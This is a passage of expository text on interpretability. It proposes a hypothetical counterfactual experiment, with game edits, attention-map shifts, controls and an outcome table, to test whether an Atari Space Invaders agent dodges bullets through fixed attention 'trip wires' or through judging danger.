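The claim about trip wires is specific enough to test in this way. The following example is an illustration, not a reported experiment. Mott and colleagues observed a bright spot on each side of the player's ship in Space Invaders and concluded that the ship moves away when a bullet crosses one of them. The main alternative is that the agent judges whether a bullet is dangerous, and the spots merely lie where dangerous bullets usually pass.

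A researcher would save the game and the agent's two memories just as an enemy fires, then run an unchanged copy to see where the bright spots are when the bullet arrives. The researcher would then restart from the saved moment and change the bullet's column before it starts to fall, so the agent's memory never holds an old position for the bullet and every frame looks like ordinary play. A dodge could be defined as the ship moving away from the bullet within five of the agent's steps, or 20 frames.

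In one version, the bullet falls between the two spots, straight towards the ship, so it misses the trip wire but is still a threat. In another, the bullet passes through one of the spots, but a shield beneath it keeps it from reaching the ship. The researcher should pick moments when a shield is already there, because adding or removing shields changes the game in other ways. The PPO agents in *HackAtari* lost almost a third of their score without shields.

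Changing the bullet's path may also change the attention map. If the bright spot follows the bullet, the agent is tracking it, which is already evidence against a trip wire at a set distance from the ship. The researcher could keep the spots in place by reusing the map from the unchanged copy.

The next step leaves the game alone and moves the attention. If A(i, j) is the weight at row i and column j of the head with the bright spots, the researcher replaces it with

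A′(i, j) = A(i, j − 3)

which moves the whole map three columns to the right, or 24 pixels on the screen. Moving a spot away from a bullet tests whether the agent needs that spot to detect it. Moving a spot onto the path of a harmless bullet is a more direct test of the trip wire, because the bullet now crosses an attended point without having come any closer to the ship.

Finally, the test needs control changes of the same size. The researcher moves a bullet that is far from the ship by the same distance, and shifts a different head's map by the same three columns. If the ship also dodges after these changes, it may be reacting to any disturbance.

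| Change | If the ship dodges | If the ship doesn't dodge |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet misses both spots but would hit the ship | The agent can detect danger without the trip wire | Supports the trip wire |
| Bullet crosses a spot but a shield would stop it | Supports the trip wire | Crossing the spot isn't enough; the agent also takes account of the danger |
| Spot moved away from a dangerous bullet, game unchanged | Information about the bullet reaches the policy by another route | The agent needs attention at that spot, as it would for a trip wire or for tracking |
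| Spot moved onto a harmless bullet's path, game unchanged | Supports the trip wire | The agent also uses the bullet's position |
| Distant bullet moved, or another head's map shifted | The ship may react to any change, so dodges in the other tests prove little | The control works as intended |

Suppose the ship dodges in 90 of 100 unchanged games. If it also dodges 85 times when the bullet misses both spots, but only 15 times when a shield would stop the bullet and 5 times in the controls, the trip-wire explanation is wrong for this agent, however convincing the videos look. If it instead dodged 15 times when the bullet missed both spots and 85 times when a shield would stop the bullet, with the same result in the controls, the explanation would have passed a test it could easily have failed. Repeating the test with several separately trained agents would show whether the result is due to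 the design or specific to one agent.
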